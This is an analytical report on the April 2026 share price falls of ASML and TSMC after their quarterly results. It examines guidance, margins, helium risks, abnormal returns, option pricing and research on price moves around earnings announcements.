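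Analysts on the call nevertheless asked repeatedly about the figure of 80 machines. They asked whether it would satisfy demand, what ASML meant by "at least", and whether a shortage of EUV machines could hold back the growth of AI. ASML replied that the figure reflected its current discussions with customers, that it reviewed its capacity every month, and that it did not consider itself a bottleneck. It also said its suppliers, including the German optics maker Zeiss, had prepared for about 90 low-NA machines a year. At the price SK Hynix appears to be paying, ten more machines would bring in about €2.3 billion.

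Dassen had been less definite in the morning video, saying that ASML could reach 80 "if customer demand really underpins that". On the call, Fouquet presented the expansion as under way, without that condition. An investor who had watched only the video could have worried that the orders were not there yet. Analysts who asked whether 80 was enough worried instead that ASML would be unable to meet demand.

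Either worry could lower expectations for 2027 sales, but a shortage of capacity would not be evidence that the AI boom was fading. Customers unable to get a machine in 2027 might take it in 2028. It would be worse for ASML if they learned to manage with fewer machines. Analysts' questions on the call show that they cared about the capacity limit, but the selling had started hours earlier, so the questions are weak evidence that the limit caused it.

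### The missing order figure

ASML said order intake "continues to be very strong" but gave no figure to compare with the €13.2 billion it reported in January. The lack of a figure made its second-quarter sales forecast, which was below the consensus, more important.

ASML's free cash flow, the cash left after running and investing in the business, was a rough and discouraging clue about orders. It was minus €2.6 billion, which Dassen attributed largely to the timing of down payments, the part of a machine's price that customers pay in advance. Deposits on the record fourth-quarter orders may well have arrived before the end of the year, leaving less to collect in the first quarter. But a drop in new orders would also have reduced deposits, and outsiders could not rule that out without an order figure.

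ASML also gave investors little new information about later years. When an analyst asked how far ahead its customers' plans extended, the company said 2028 was too far away to discuss. Its forecast for 2030 was €44 billion to €60 billion in sales, which it planned to update at an investor meeting in 2027. ASML acknowledged that AI had made some of its older assumptions about how much new capacity chipmakers would build outdated, but it did not yet have replacement figures.

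Aixtron, a much smaller German maker of chip equipment, also raised its forecast in time for trading on 15 April, and its shares rose 20%. Its first-quarter revenue was €59 million, well below the €67.5 million that analysts expected, but its orders rose 29% from a year earlier to €171 million. The orders may have helped the shares, but investors may have cared more that Aixtron raised the midpoint of its annual sales forecast by 8%, twice ASML's increase.

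Some analysts were pleased with ASML's results even without an order figure. Michael Roeg of the bank Degroof Petercam said the new guidance raised estimates of 2026 sales by 4% and that ASML's managers had "smiles on their faces", RTÉ reported. ASML raised the midpoint of its own forecast by 4%, but analysts had already expected most of that increase.

Menon expected the results to lead to only a "slight" increase in forecasts, according to Maliarenko. Such a small increase gave investors little reason to pay more for shares that had already risen so much.

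## TSMC's results and its fall on 16 and 17 April

TSMC reported on Thursday 16 April, a day after ASML, and both its first-quarter results and its second-quarter forecast beat expectations. Revenue in US dollars rose 40.6% from a year earlier to $35.9 billion, according to TSMC, just above the $34.6 billion to $35.8 billion it had forecast in January. Early estimates based on its monthly sales had put revenue within that range. Net profit was NT$572.5 billion, 5% more than the NT$543.3 billion analysts expected, according to Reuters' *TSMC Q1 profit jumps 58% to record, beats expectations* (2026).

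Investors had known the quarter's sales for six days, so the surprise was in the margins. The gross margin was 66.2%, against an expected 64.5%, according to Newsquawk's *TSMC (TSM/2330 TT) Q1 2026 (TWD) Net Income 572.5bln* (2026). The operating margin, which also allows for research, sales and administration costs, was 58.1%. That was three percentage points above the consensus, according to *Greater N3 capacity expansion* (2026) by the broker KGI. Three points of TSMC's revenue come to about NT$28 billion after tax, nearly all of the profit above consensus. But KGI had forecast about as much profit as TSMC reported.

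TSMC's forecast for the second quarter was more of a surprise. Wallstreetcn's *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings Call* (2026) put the market's estimates at $38.11 billion for revenue and 64.1% for gross margin, both below the ranges TSMC announced.

| | Analysts' forecast | TSMC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter net profit | NT$543.3 billion | NT$572.5 billion | +5% |
| First-quarter gross margin | 64.5% | 66.2% | +1.7 points |
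| Second-quarter revenue | $38.11 billion | $39.0–40.2 billion | +4% at the midpoint |
| Second-quarter gross margin | 64.1% | 65.5–67.5% | +2.4 points at the midpoint |

At the midpoints of TSMC's forecast ranges, second-quarter gross profit would be $26.3 billion, 8% more than the analysts' figures imply. ASML's forecast the day before had implied 6% less gross profit than analysts expected. A weak forecast for the next quarter was the best-supported company-level reason for ASML's fall, but it cannot explain TSMC's.

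TSMC expected a tax rate of about 20% in the second quarter because it would have to set money aside for a tax on undistributed profits. That would make the quarter's net profit about 3% lower than at its usual rate of 17% to 18%. But TSMC kept its January forecast of 17% to 18% for the whole year, so the extra tax affected only the timing of profits.

### The forecast for the year

In January Wei expected TSMC's dollar revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026. In April he raised his forecast to "above 30%", according to LSEG's call transcript, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

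Barchart's *Profit Surged at TSMC. Why Is the Stock Still Falling After Earnings?* (2026) nevertheless blamed the fall partly on TSMC's "decision to maintain, rather than lift" its outlook for the year significantly. If that means TSMC left its forecast unchanged, the transcript contradicts it. That would be an easy mistake, since Wei began the sentence by saying that the company would "maintain strong confidence", but the growth figure he then gave was higher than January's. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expects 2026 sales to grow more than 30%* (2026) and Wu's Bloomberg article, *TSMC raises 2026 outlook in sign of confidence in AI demand* (2026), both called the new forecast an upgrade.

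A fairer complaint is that the increase was small and vague. JPMorgan was already forecasting growth of 35%. TSMC's forecast of "above 30%" did not confirm that figure, and it was consistent with slower growth in the second half of the year than in the first. UBS analyst Sunny Lin asked how far above 30% growth might go, and Wei said he would give a more precise number in July.

The July number was slightly above 40%, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), so the April forecast was very cautious. Investors could not know that in April, and those who had hoped TSMC would endorse 35% or more had some reason to be disappointed.

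### The share price in New York and Taipei

TSMC's call began at 14:00 in Taipei, after the stock market had closed. The shares had risen only 0.24% that day, to a record close of NT$2,085. Alex Huang, an analyst at Mega International Investment Services, said in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares extend strength to end above 37,000 points* (2026) that investors were waiting for the call.

Investors in New York could therefore trade on the results first. After the brief overnight gain, the ADRs were down about 3% during Thursday's session. Taipei investors could first trade on the results on Friday, when the shares fell 2.64% to NT$2,030 and the Taiex fell 0.88%. Both falls were reactions to the same news, so adding them together would count it twice. Traders in Taipei also knew about the fall in New York before their own market opened, so the two falls were not independent.

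The fall in Taipei reduced TSMC's market value by about NT$1.43 trillion ($45 billion), or two and a half times the profit it had just reported. Most investors who had bought recently had still made money. The shares had risen from about NT$1,955 on 9 April, the day before TSMC announced its record quarterly revenue, to NT$2,085 on the 16th, and Friday's fall erased less than half of that gain.

### Profit-taking

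Dealers in Taipei said that investors were taking profits. Some earlier evidence supports this explanation, though dealers can give it after almost any fall. On 10 April, Focus Taiwan quoted an analyst as saying that investors were buying TSMC because they expected good news from the following week's call.

Gains in other Taiwanese shares also suggest that investors did not think demand for AI chips was fading. On Friday small and medium-sized electronics companies helped push Taipei's over-the-counter index, which is separate from the Taiex, to a record, Chiang reported. On Monday two of TSMC's suppliers rose, according to Focus Taiwan. Marketech, which provides engineering services, gained 10%, and Scientech, which makes chip-assembly equipment, gained 6.32%. Both companies depend on TSMC's expansion.

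TSMC itself did not recover on Monday. It traded as high as NT$2,055, but late selling left it at NT$2,025, slightly below Friday's close. Kevin Su of Hua Nan Securities expected it to settle around NT$2,055. One session is too short to show whether the selling was temporary.

Profit-taking is also an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't show why buyers were no longer willing to pay NT$2,085 for the shares these investors sold. There may have been fewer buyers than sellers, but something in the results may also have put buyers off.

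### Margins

One possible reason for the fall is that TSMC expected pressure on its margins in the second half of the year. Its newest chips, the 2-nanometre generation, went into mass production at the end of 2025. A new production line is expensive from the start because TSMC has to write off the cost of the machines even while output is low. New factories outside Taiwan also earn less than the established ones at home. Both lower the company's average margin, an effect TSMC calls dilution.

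Wendell Huang, the finance chief, discussed these effects on all three calls between January and July:

| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometre chips | 2–3 points off the 2026 margin, starting in the second half | Same | 3–4 points off the second-half margin |
| Overseas factories | 2–3 points in the early years, 3–4 later | Same | Same |
| 3-nanometre chips | Margin to reach the company average sometime in 2026 | To reach it in the second half | Not in his prepared remarks |
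| Chemicals and gases | No warning | Prices likely to rise, effect unknown | No warning in his prepared remarks |

TSMC had therefore given investors both dilution figures three months before the shares fell. Investors could also have worked out that the effect in the second half would be larger than the full-year figure. If 2-nanometre chips reduced the full-year margin by 2 to 3 percentage points but had no effect until July, they would reduce the second-half margin by roughly 4 to 6 points. In July TSMC estimated a smaller reduction for that half, of 3 to 4 points.

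It is hard to see why a warning that had not changed would cause a fall on this particular day. Some investors may have paid attention to it only when Huang repeated it, but he did so alongside a second-quarter margin forecast well above the consensus, which should have more than made up for it.

The margin also held up better than the warnings suggested. It rose to 67.7% in the second quarter, above the top of the range TSMC forecast in April. 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, put it at 66.4% for the third quarter. That was still slightly higher than in the first quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed the third-quarter decline to growing shipments of 2-nanometre chips.

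### Chemicals, gases and helium

The warning about chemicals and gases was new. Huang said the war was likely to raise some of their prices, which might affect profitability, but that it was too early to say by how much. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and CapEx, buoyed by 'multiyear AI megatrend'* (2026) put the warning in its headline.

TSMC's high margins limit the damage from rising material prices. At the midpoint of its second-quarter forecast, production costs would be 33.5% of revenue, and they would have to rise by 3% to reduce the gross margin by one percentage point. Huang did not say what share of these costs is spent on chemicals and gases. If it were a tenth, for example, their prices would have to rise by 30% to have that effect.

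TSMC's Taipei shares fell by more than that, losing 2.64%. Its operating margin would have to shrink by about 1.5 percentage points for profits to drop as much, and the loss would have to be permanent to justify the fall in the shares. In the same example, chemicals and gases would have to rise 45% in price and stay there, and TSMC would have to be unable to pass any of the increase on to customers. Morningstar's *TSMC earnings* (2026) considered the higher costs less important than margin dilution from 2-nanometre chips and overseas factories. Morningstar kept its estimate of the shares' fair value at NT$2,700.

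A shortage would be more serious than high prices because it could stop production. The main worry was helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers and detect leaks. Taiwan News reported that Iran had attacked Qatar's Ras Laffan helium complex with drones on 2 March and ballistic missiles on 18 March, and that there were no plans to restart it. Qatar normally provides about 30% of the world's helium.

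Huang told investors that TSMC bought helium from several regions, held reserves and expected no near-term disruption. UBS analysts predicted "limited disruption", according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*. A week after the call, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) reported no immediate threat to chip production.

Huang's reassurance about energy covered a shorter period. He said Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May, about six weeks ahead, and was looking for more. A long war could still have caused trouble after that.

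But investors had known about the damage in Qatar for four weeks, and TSMC's shares had set records on each of the three days up to the results. Hopes of peace talks were also rising on the day of the call. Only Huang's warning about prices was new, and it was too vague for investors to quantify.

The helium shortage never came. Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* later reported that helium prices for immediate delivery had more than doubled early in the war, but that chipmakers had long-term contracts with suppliers.

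### Smartphones

TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 11% from the previous quarter and made up 26% of total revenue. Barchart saw a possible plateau in TSMC's business outside AI, including smartphones and PCs. Wei acknowledged on the call that expensive memory chips were weakening both markets. He added that high-end phones, which suit TSMC best, were still doing better.

Smartphone revenue fell by about NT$40 billion, while revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose by about NT$116 billion. Investors already knew TSMC's total revenue, so the new information was the split between the two categories. The split should have pleased anyone who owned TSMC because of AI, though it also made the company more dependent on AI spending. Nvidia had apparently overtaken Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2025, with 19% of revenue against 17%, according to Tom's Hardware.

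Some of the 11% drop in smartphone revenue was probably seasonal. Smartphone revenue had risen 11% in the last quarter of 2025. It fell another 4% in the second quarter of 2026 and then rose 10% in the third. Weak demand for cheaper phones was a problem for the industry, but it is a poor explanation for a fall of this size in TSMC's shares.

### What analysts asked about

The eight analysts who asked questions on the call mainly asked whether TSMC could build enough capacity, whether customers would go elsewhere if it could not, and how much profit it intended to make from the shortage. None mentioned helium, chemicals or the war.

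Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked how long supply would remain short of demand. Wei replied that a new factory takes two to three years to build and that he expected supply to stay very tight. TSMC does not usually add capacity for a generation of chips after reaching its target, but it was making an exception for 3-nanometre chips. It planned to start production at new factories in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. KGI estimated that the expansion could raise 3-nanometre capacity by a further 40% to 45% by the end of 2028.

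Wei also said TSMC now expected capex towards the top of its January range because demand was strong and the company was working to get equipment sooner. Some investors see rising capex as a danger in itself. Lin asked whether capex would grow faster than sales, and Huang said sales would continue to grow faster if TSMC did its job right.

Four of the eight analysts asked about competition. Hariharan asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's project to make chips for his own companies, and suggested that TSMC was losing some business mainly because its factories were full. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked about EMIB, Intel's method for packaging very large AI chips. Charles Shi of Needham asked about a new Nvidia processor, the LPU, which Samsung was making. Wei said that TSMC was working with its customer on the next version, and that there were "no shortcuts" for newcomers to chipmaking.

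Morningstar thought competition was already holding the share price down and investors were "overly wary" of Intel's packaging. The analysts' questions support the first point. But Terafab, EMIB and Samsung's work for Nvidia were public before the call, and Wei did not announce the loss of a customer. Worries about competition may have made investors less willing to pay record prices, but nothing on the call made those worries much worse.

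Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research and Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked about long-term profitability. TSMC's target was a gross margin of "56% and higher", about ten points below what it had just earned. Ten percent of first-quarter revenue equals NT$113 billion, or about 17% of the quarter's operating profit. Fontanelli pointed out that other companies in the AI supply chain were making exceptional profits and asked whether TSMC would aim higher. Huang said the company would update investors if its plans changed. Wei told Lu TSMC regarded its customers as partners and did not change its prices dramatically.

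Those answers would have discouraged anyone hoping that TSMC would use the shortage to charge much more. But TSMC had set the target in January and described it as a minimum, and neither Barchart nor the Taipei dealers cited it as a reason for the fall.

On the day of the results, KGI raised its forecasts of TSMC's earnings by 6% for 2026 and 10% for 2027, and its price target from NT$2,420 to NT$2,600. The shares fell 2.64% in Taipei, so investors were paying about 8% less than before for each dollar of 2026 earnings that KGI expected.

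## How large the falls were compared with the market and with earlier results

A share can fall because of bad news about the company or because the whole market is falling. To separate the two, analysts calculate the abnormal return, which is the share's actual move minus the move they would expect given the market's move that day.

abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

β measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α, which is close to zero, is the share's average daily gain when the market is flat. The simplest version sets β at 1 and α at 0, which means subtracting the market's move from the share's.

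ASML fell 4.2% in Amsterdam on 15 April while the STOXX 600 fell 0.4%, so ASML's abnormal return was −3.8%. Chip shares tend to swing more than the market, but adjusting for this makes little difference because the market barely moved that day. Even with a β of 2, the abnormal return would be −3.4%. ASML did worse still compared with other European technology shares, which rose by roughly 1.5%.

TSMC's shares fell 2.64% in Taipei on 17 April and the Taiex fell 0.88%, which gives an abnormal return of about −1.8%. But TSMC itself caused much of the index's fall, so a fairer comparison is with all the other shares. If w is TSMC's weight in the index and r is the return on everything else, then:

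−0.88 = w × (−2.64) + (1 − w) × r

Estimates of TSMC's weight in the index differ. Bruyas (2026), in *Taiwan stocks fall 376 points amid market overheating fears*, put it at roughly a third, while Focus Taiwan put it at over 40%. Focus Taiwan also reported that TSMC's fall from NT$2,055 to NT$2,025 on Monday 20 April took about 240 points off the index, or about 8 points per Taiwan dollar. At that rate, TSMC accounted for about 16,200 of the index's 36,959 points at Monday's close, or about 44%.

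| | Share's move | Comparison | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML against the STOXX 600 | −4.2% | −0.4% | −3.8% |
| ASML against other European technology shares | −4.2% | about +1.5% | −5.7% |
| TSMC against the whole Taiex | −2.64% | −0.88% | −1.8% |
| TSMC against the rest, if its weight is a third | −2.64% | 0.0% | −2.6% |
| TSMC against the rest, if its weight is 40% | −2.64% | +0.3% | −2.9% |
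| TSMC against the rest, if its weight is 44% | −2.64% | +0.5% | −3.1% |

The rest of the Taiwanese market was therefore flat or slightly up, whichever weight is right. The higher weights fit the evidence better. At 8 points per Taiwan dollar, TSMC's NT$55 fall on Friday took about 440 points off the index. The index lost only 327.68 points, Chiang reported, so other shares must have added about 110. By contrast, the Taiex fell 6.47% the day after TSMC's July results, according to Focus Taiwan.

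### Daily swings and option prices

In New York, TSMC's ADRs closed down 3.13% on 16 April, according to Barchart's *TSMC* (2026). That was an ordinary daily move at the time. The ADR's annualised 20-day volatility averaged 47.6% in April, according to Options Analysis Suite's *TSM Options History* (2026). That is equivalent to about 3% a day (47.6% divided by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year). If daily moves followed a bell curve, a share this volatile would fall by 3.13% or more on about one day in seven.

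The war had made those weeks unusually volatile, however. In a calmer month the same fall would have stood out more.

Option prices from before the results give a second way to judge the size of the falls. A call option gains value when the share price rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. Someone who buys one of each, with strike prices equal to the current share price, profits if the price moves far enough in either direction. The combined cost of the two options is therefore a rough measure of the move that traders expect.

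Options implied a 4.14% move in TSMC shares by Friday 17 April, according to Barchart's *TSMC's Perfect Execution Streak Leaves No Room for the AI Slowdown* (2026). The ADR fell by less than that, 3.13%, then rose 1.97% on Friday to end 1.2% below its price before the results.

ASML's 4.2% fall in Amsterdam was also smaller than the 5.5% move that options had implied. But its New York shares lost 2.41% on 15 April and another 4.79% on 16 April, the day TSMC reported, according to Barchart's *ASML Reports Earnings Tomorrow After Raising Guidance Twice* (2026). Over the two days they lost 7.1%. The second day's fall is odd if investors were reacting to TSMC's results, because TSMC had just said it would spend towards the top of its capex range.

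Even the two-day loss was within the range traders had allowed for. Hoorelbeke (2026), in *ASML earnings*, calculated on 10 April that options implied a move of about 8% by the 17th, when the shares were trading at €1,220 to €1,230. ASML closed in New York on 16 April at the equivalent of roughly €1,200, so the fall had erased little more than the gains of the few days before the results.

Options on TSMC also became cheaper after its results. The volatility implied by their prices had its largest daily drop of the month on 16 April, according to Options Analysis Suite. Traders were evidently not rushing to insure against a deeper fall, though option prices usually drop after results because the main uncertainty has gone.

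### What happened after earlier results

People are more likely to remember falls than rises, partly because of news coverage. *Stock Market Performance in the Media* (2026) found that German news was more likely to cover a fall in the DAX, the main German share index, than a rise. The table below includes every set of results in Barchart's records for the two companies from April 2024 to January 2026, whether the shares rose or fell, because a list of famous falls would be a poor guide to how the shares usually move after results.

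Barchart gives each move in dollars and as a percentage, and dividing the dollar move by the percentage gives the share price. The last two columns compare the closing price on results day with the price just before each of the next two sets of results, about three and six months later. All prices are from New York and exclude dividends.

| Results | Move on the day | About three months later | About six months later |
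|---|---|---|---|
| **Falls** | | | |
| TSMC, April 2024 | −4.9% | +29% | +42% |
| ASML, July 2024 | −12.7% | −6% | −27% |
| ASML, October 2024 | −16.3% | −6% | −6% |
| ASML, April 2025 | −7.1% | +30% | +55% |
| ASML, July 2025 | −8.3% | +30% | +93% |
| TSMC, October 2025 | −1.6% | +9% | +25% |
| ASML, January 2026 | −2.2% | +7% | +25% |
| *Average after a fall* | | *+13%* | *+29%* |
| **Rises** | | | |
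| TSMC, July 2024 | +0.4% | +9% | +20% |
| TSMC, October 2024 | +9.8% | +1% | −26% |
| TSMC, January 2025 | +3.9% | −29% | +11% |
| ASML, January 2025 | +4.3% | −4% | +16% |
| TSMC, April 2025 | +0.05% | +57% | +101% |
| TSMC, July 2025 | +3.4% | +24% | +33% |
| ASML, October 2025 | +2.7% | +44% | +50% |
| TSMC, January 2026 | +4.4% | +10% | +23% |
| *Average after a rise* | | *+14%* | *+28%* |

The shares did about equally well after falls and after rises. Both averages are high because AI shares boomed during the period. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference, because the three-month figures vary so much that chance could hide even a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups.

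Both falls in April 2026 were smaller than the companies' average share price moves on earlier results days. ASML's New York shares fell 2.41%, compared with an average move of 7.7% on the seven earlier results days. TSMC's shares fell slightly less than their average move of 3.55%.

TSMC's ADR also fell on the day after seven of the eight earlier results, even when it had made good gains on the first day, which is consistent with investors selling on the news. In April 2026 it instead fell on the first day and partly recovered on the second.

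The earlier falls often had more serious causes than anything either company reported in April 2026. In October 2024 ASML reported orders of €2.6 billion, when analysts had expected €5.6 billion, and cut its forecast for 2025, according to Spreadex's *ASML Dents AI Sentiment Later Reversed by TSMC*. Two days later TSMC raised its forecast, its shares jumped, and other chip shares recovered their losses. ASML had been right to be cautious about its own business, and its shares were still lower six months later.

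In July 2025 ASML said it could not confirm that it would grow in 2026, and its shares fell 11%. Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in *One of the most critical AI companies in the world* that this could be "a canary in the coal mine" for AI. By January 2026, ASML was reporting record orders and its shares had nearly doubled.

April 2024 is the closest precedent, because both companies' shares fell after results in the same week. ASML's orders had missed forecasts, and its shares fell as much as 6.4% during the day in Amsterdam (Koc, 2024, *Dutch semiconductor giant ASML blames 'transition year' as high-end chip demand slumps*). 24/7 Wall Street asked whether the AI rally was over, but blamed weak demand for phones, cars and ordinary servers more than AI. TSMC's ADR gained 29% over the next three months.

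Both shares falling after results in the same quarter is not especially rare. Over the eight quarters before April 2026, ASML fell after results six times and TSMC twice, and both fell in the same quarter once. If the two moves were unrelated, both would be expected to fall in one or two of the eight quarters.

The two falls of April 2026 are also not independent evidence, because the companies share customers, their shares had climbed together on the same hopes, and they reported within about a day of each other. Their abnormal returns are good evidence that investors valued both companies less after the results than before, for reasons that did not apply to the market as a whole. But it is impossible to tell from the two prices alone whether those investors expected weaker AI demand, disliked a particular forecast or wanted to take their profits, because each would have produced the same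 fall.

### Research on price moves around results

A much larger sample gives some support to the idea that investors sell on the news. It covers about 294,000 quarterly earnings announcements by US companies between 1971 and 2005, ranked by how much each company's shares had risen over the previous 12 months. The top 1% beat the market by an average of 1.58% in the five trading days up to their results, then trailed it by 1.86% in the five days after. Across all companies, shares beat the market by an average of 0.30% in the days up to results and trailed it by about 0.1% in the days after.

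Small investors seem to have caused part of the pattern. In the days before results, trades of $50,000 or less in these top shares leaned more towards buying than usual, while trades of $100,000 or more did not. The extra buying stopped after the results.

In the year before their April 2026 results, ASML's and TSMC's New York shares gained about 122% and 148%. In the US sample, the top tenth of shares, with an average gain of 154%, is a better match for them than the top 1%, which had gained almost 400% on average and were mostly small companies. The top tenth trailed the market by only 0.71% in the five days after results, less than a fifth of ASML's abnormal return on 15 April and about a quarter of TSMC's on 17 April. Even if the pattern has continued since 2005, it explains only a small part of the two falls.

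For decades, shares in companies that beat forecasts tended to keep rising in the weeks after results, and shares in those that missed tended to keep falling, as if investors were slow to absorb the news. Martineau, in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, tested this on about 312,000 US announcements from 1984 to 2019. He measured the surprise as the gap between actual and forecast earnings per share, divided by the share price. He found that prices now adjust on the day of the announcement. Since 2006, surprises have not predicted returns over the following 60 trading days, except among the smallest companies, where the effect lasted until about 2016.

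Two papers accepted for publication in 2025 disagreed about whether share prices still drift in the direction of an earnings surprise, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor at UCLA, reran one of the tests on data from 2001 to 2024. With every company included, the drift was just statistically significant, with a t-statistic of 2.18 against the usual threshold of about 2. Without the smallest companies, which make up about 3% of the market's value, the t-statistic fell to 1.43. There is therefore little reason to expect a drift in either direction for companies as large as ASML and TSMC. Even if the old pattern held, their shares would have been expected to rise after the results, because both companies beat earnings forecasts in April.

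Martineau's measure also shows that the quarter's profit mattered little. TSMC beat the forecast by $0.18 per ADR, about 0.05% of the price, and the ADR then lost $11.75. Investors were mostly revaluing the profits they expected in later years, or responding to something other than profits.

The cause of a price move is often hard to identify. Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, tried to measure how much of the US stock market's movement came from news. They first estimated how far dividends, industrial production, interest rates and other economic figures differed from predictions based on past data. These surprises explained about a fifth of the variation in monthly returns from 1926 to 1985, and looser methods raised that to about a third.

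They then looked at 49 major events, such as wars and elections. The market moved by an average of 1.46% on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days, a difference too small to account for the rest. They also checked the *New York Times* for explanations of the 50 largest daily moves since 1946. For several of those moves, including a fall of 6.73% in September 1946, the newspaper reported no real reason.

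CBS News' *What moves stock prices?* reported on a later repeat of the exercise, which found that large moves, including those of October 2008, were if anything harder to explain. For *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, however, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) used a much larger sample, having readers go through next-day newspaper reports on 8,049 large daily moves in 19 countries. They found that the share of moves without a known cause in the United States and Britain fell from about 35% to 10% over 90 years.

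Smaller moves were harder to explain. US newspapers gave no reason for 17% of market moves between 2% and 2.5%, and for 43% of moves on randomly sampled ordinary days. Baker and colleagues did not determine whether the news justified the size of a move. A journalist can correctly name the event that set off a 4% fall even if the event justified a fall of only 1%.

Those studies all concern whole markets, whereas *Which News Moves Stock Prices?* (Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, 2013) looked at individual companies, using software to identify news relevant to each one. On days with such news, the market's movement explained 16% of the variation in a company's share price, compared with 33% on days without it. After extreme moves, shares tended to continue in the same direction if there had been identifiable news and to reverse if there had not. Results are news, so this pattern would favour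 further falls over a quick rebound, although the April moves were hardly extreme. In New York the next day, ASML's shares continued to fall and TSMC's recovered more than half of their loss.

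## The warning-sign reading and the arguments behind it

Zerohedge published its post on the afternoon of Thursday 16 April, when TSMC's ADRs were down 2.3%. The headline, *Taiwan Semi Slides Despite Record Results In Warning Sign For Chip Companies*, named only TSMC, but the post also covered ASML. In a single sentence near the end, Zerohedge warned that the two shares' failure to rise after good results "could be a bellwether for the wider chip industry" as more companies reported. It blamed "astronomical expectations" and noted that Nvidia's shares had dropped 5% after excellent results the quarter before.

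Most of the post is optimistic about chips. Zerohedge reported that Samsung's preliminary quarterly operating profit had risen 755%, and that Micron, an American memory maker, was heading for a gross margin of about 81%, up from 74%. It quoted Mark Li of Bernstein, who expected AI customers to fill any capacity that TSMC's other customers gave up. It also said the ADRs had risen nearly 19% from a recent low. The day's fall had so far erased about a seventh of that rise.

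CNBC ran an article the same day with a headline saying the two companies' share moves "could be a sign of what's to come from chip companies". Automated summaries of the article differ on what was to come. AllMind AI's *TSMC and ASML post-earnings stock moves could be a sign* says the reason is that share prices may already include the good news. Trade Intel's *TSMC and ASML post-earnings stock moves could be a sign* (2026) mentions broader challenges for the industry and suggests betting against both shares. Neither summary is reliable evidence of CNBC's own reasoning, but the headline is consistent with both warnings.

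A warning about share prices predicts that other chip companies' shares will also stall after strong results, even while their orders and sales keep growing, whereas one about the business predicts weaker orders and lower forecasts. Zerohedge's sentence mentions expectations and the earnings season, so it is mainly about share prices. A reader who saw only the headline would probably have worried about the business.

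Others read the same results as good news for the industry. MarketBeat took ASML's forecast and TSMC's comments as signs that the hyperscalers' spending plans were intact. Morningstar thought TSMC's new guidance supported the outlook for AI demand over the next three to five years. Analysts raised their price targets for TSMC, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Analysts rerate Taiwan Semiconductor stock after earnings*. Analysts tend to like the companies they follow, so higher targets are only modest evidence. But the warnings were based on little except two share price moves, and CNBC and Zerohedge cited the same two, so the second article adds no new evidence.

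Reading the fall in shares as a sign of a weaker industry requires an argument about demand or spending. The arguments circulating in April were that growth was peaking, that AI was a bubble, and that chip companies and their customers were spending too much.

### Peak growth

After a company's growth peaks, its sales still rise but more slowly, which can lower its share price long before sales fall. If this worried investors in April, year-on-year growth should have declined over the following quarters, and analysts should have lowered their forecasts for 2027 and beyond.

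Barchart made a mild form of the argument on 16 April, when it complained about TSMC's cautious guidance. Rao (2026) went further in *Why ASML and TSMC's Q1 2026 Results Didn't Stir Markets*, written on 28 April for Leverage Shares, which sells funds that bet on and against both shares. Rao estimated from early trends that ASML's sales would grow in 2026 at roughly half the 2025 rate, and that TSMC's would grow by around 20%.

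Those estimates are close to four times first-quarter sales. For ASML, that gives €35.1 billion, below the bottom of its own forecast, because ASML expected higher sales in the second half. For TSMC, the calculation assumes that sales stop rising after March, although TSMC had just forecast a 10% increase for the next quarter.

TSMC's own forecast gives the argument better support. Its dollar revenue grew 40.6% in the first quarter, and the midpoint of its second-quarter forecast implied 32%. The full-year forecast then sets a minimum for the second half. Revenue in 2025 was $122.4 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive. The fourth quarter brought in $33.7 billion, which TSMC said was 1.9% more than the third, so revenue in the second half of 2025 was about $66.8 billion. If revenue grew by exactly 30% in 2026 and the second quarter came in at the midpoint of $39.6 billion, then:

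second-half revenue = 122.4 × 1.30 − 35.9 − 39.6 = $83.6 billion

second-half growth = 83.6 / 66.8 − 1 = 25%

An investor who took 30% as TSMC's real expectation would have seen growth slow from about 41% to 25% within the year.

But TSMC forecast full-year growth "above 30%", so the 25% for the second half is a floor. Each extra percentage point of annual growth is worth $1.2 billion in revenue. Because the first half was nearly settled, that revenue would all come in the second half, adding 1.8 points to its growth rate. Full-year growth of about 34% would have kept second-half growth at the second quarter's 32%. In July, TSMC forecast full-year growth slightly above 40%, according to S&P Global (2026).

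The same calculation gives a different result for ASML. Its quarterly figures add up to sales of €15.4 billion in the first half of 2025 and €17.2 billion in the second (ASML, 2026). For the first half of 2026, first-quarter sales plus the midpoint of the second-quarter forecast come to €17.5 billion.

| | First-half growth | Second-half sales implied | Second-half growth implied |
|---|---|---|---|
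| TSMC, if 2026 sales grow 30% | 36% | $83.6 billion | 25% |
| TSMC, if they grow 35%, as JPMorgan forecast | 36% | $89.7 billion | 34% |
| ASML, bottom of its range (€36 billion) | 13% | €18.5 billion | 8% |
| ASML, midpoint (€38 billion) | 13% | €20.5 billion | 19% |
| ASML, top of its range (€40 billion) | 13% | €22.5 billion | 31% |

At the midpoint of its guidance, ASML's sales growth would rise from 13% in the first half of the year to 19% in the second. Any full-year total above about €37 billion would mean faster growth in the second half than in the first. This weakens the argument that peak growth explains both share price falls, because ASML's shares fell further than TSMC's even though ASML was forecasting faster growth.

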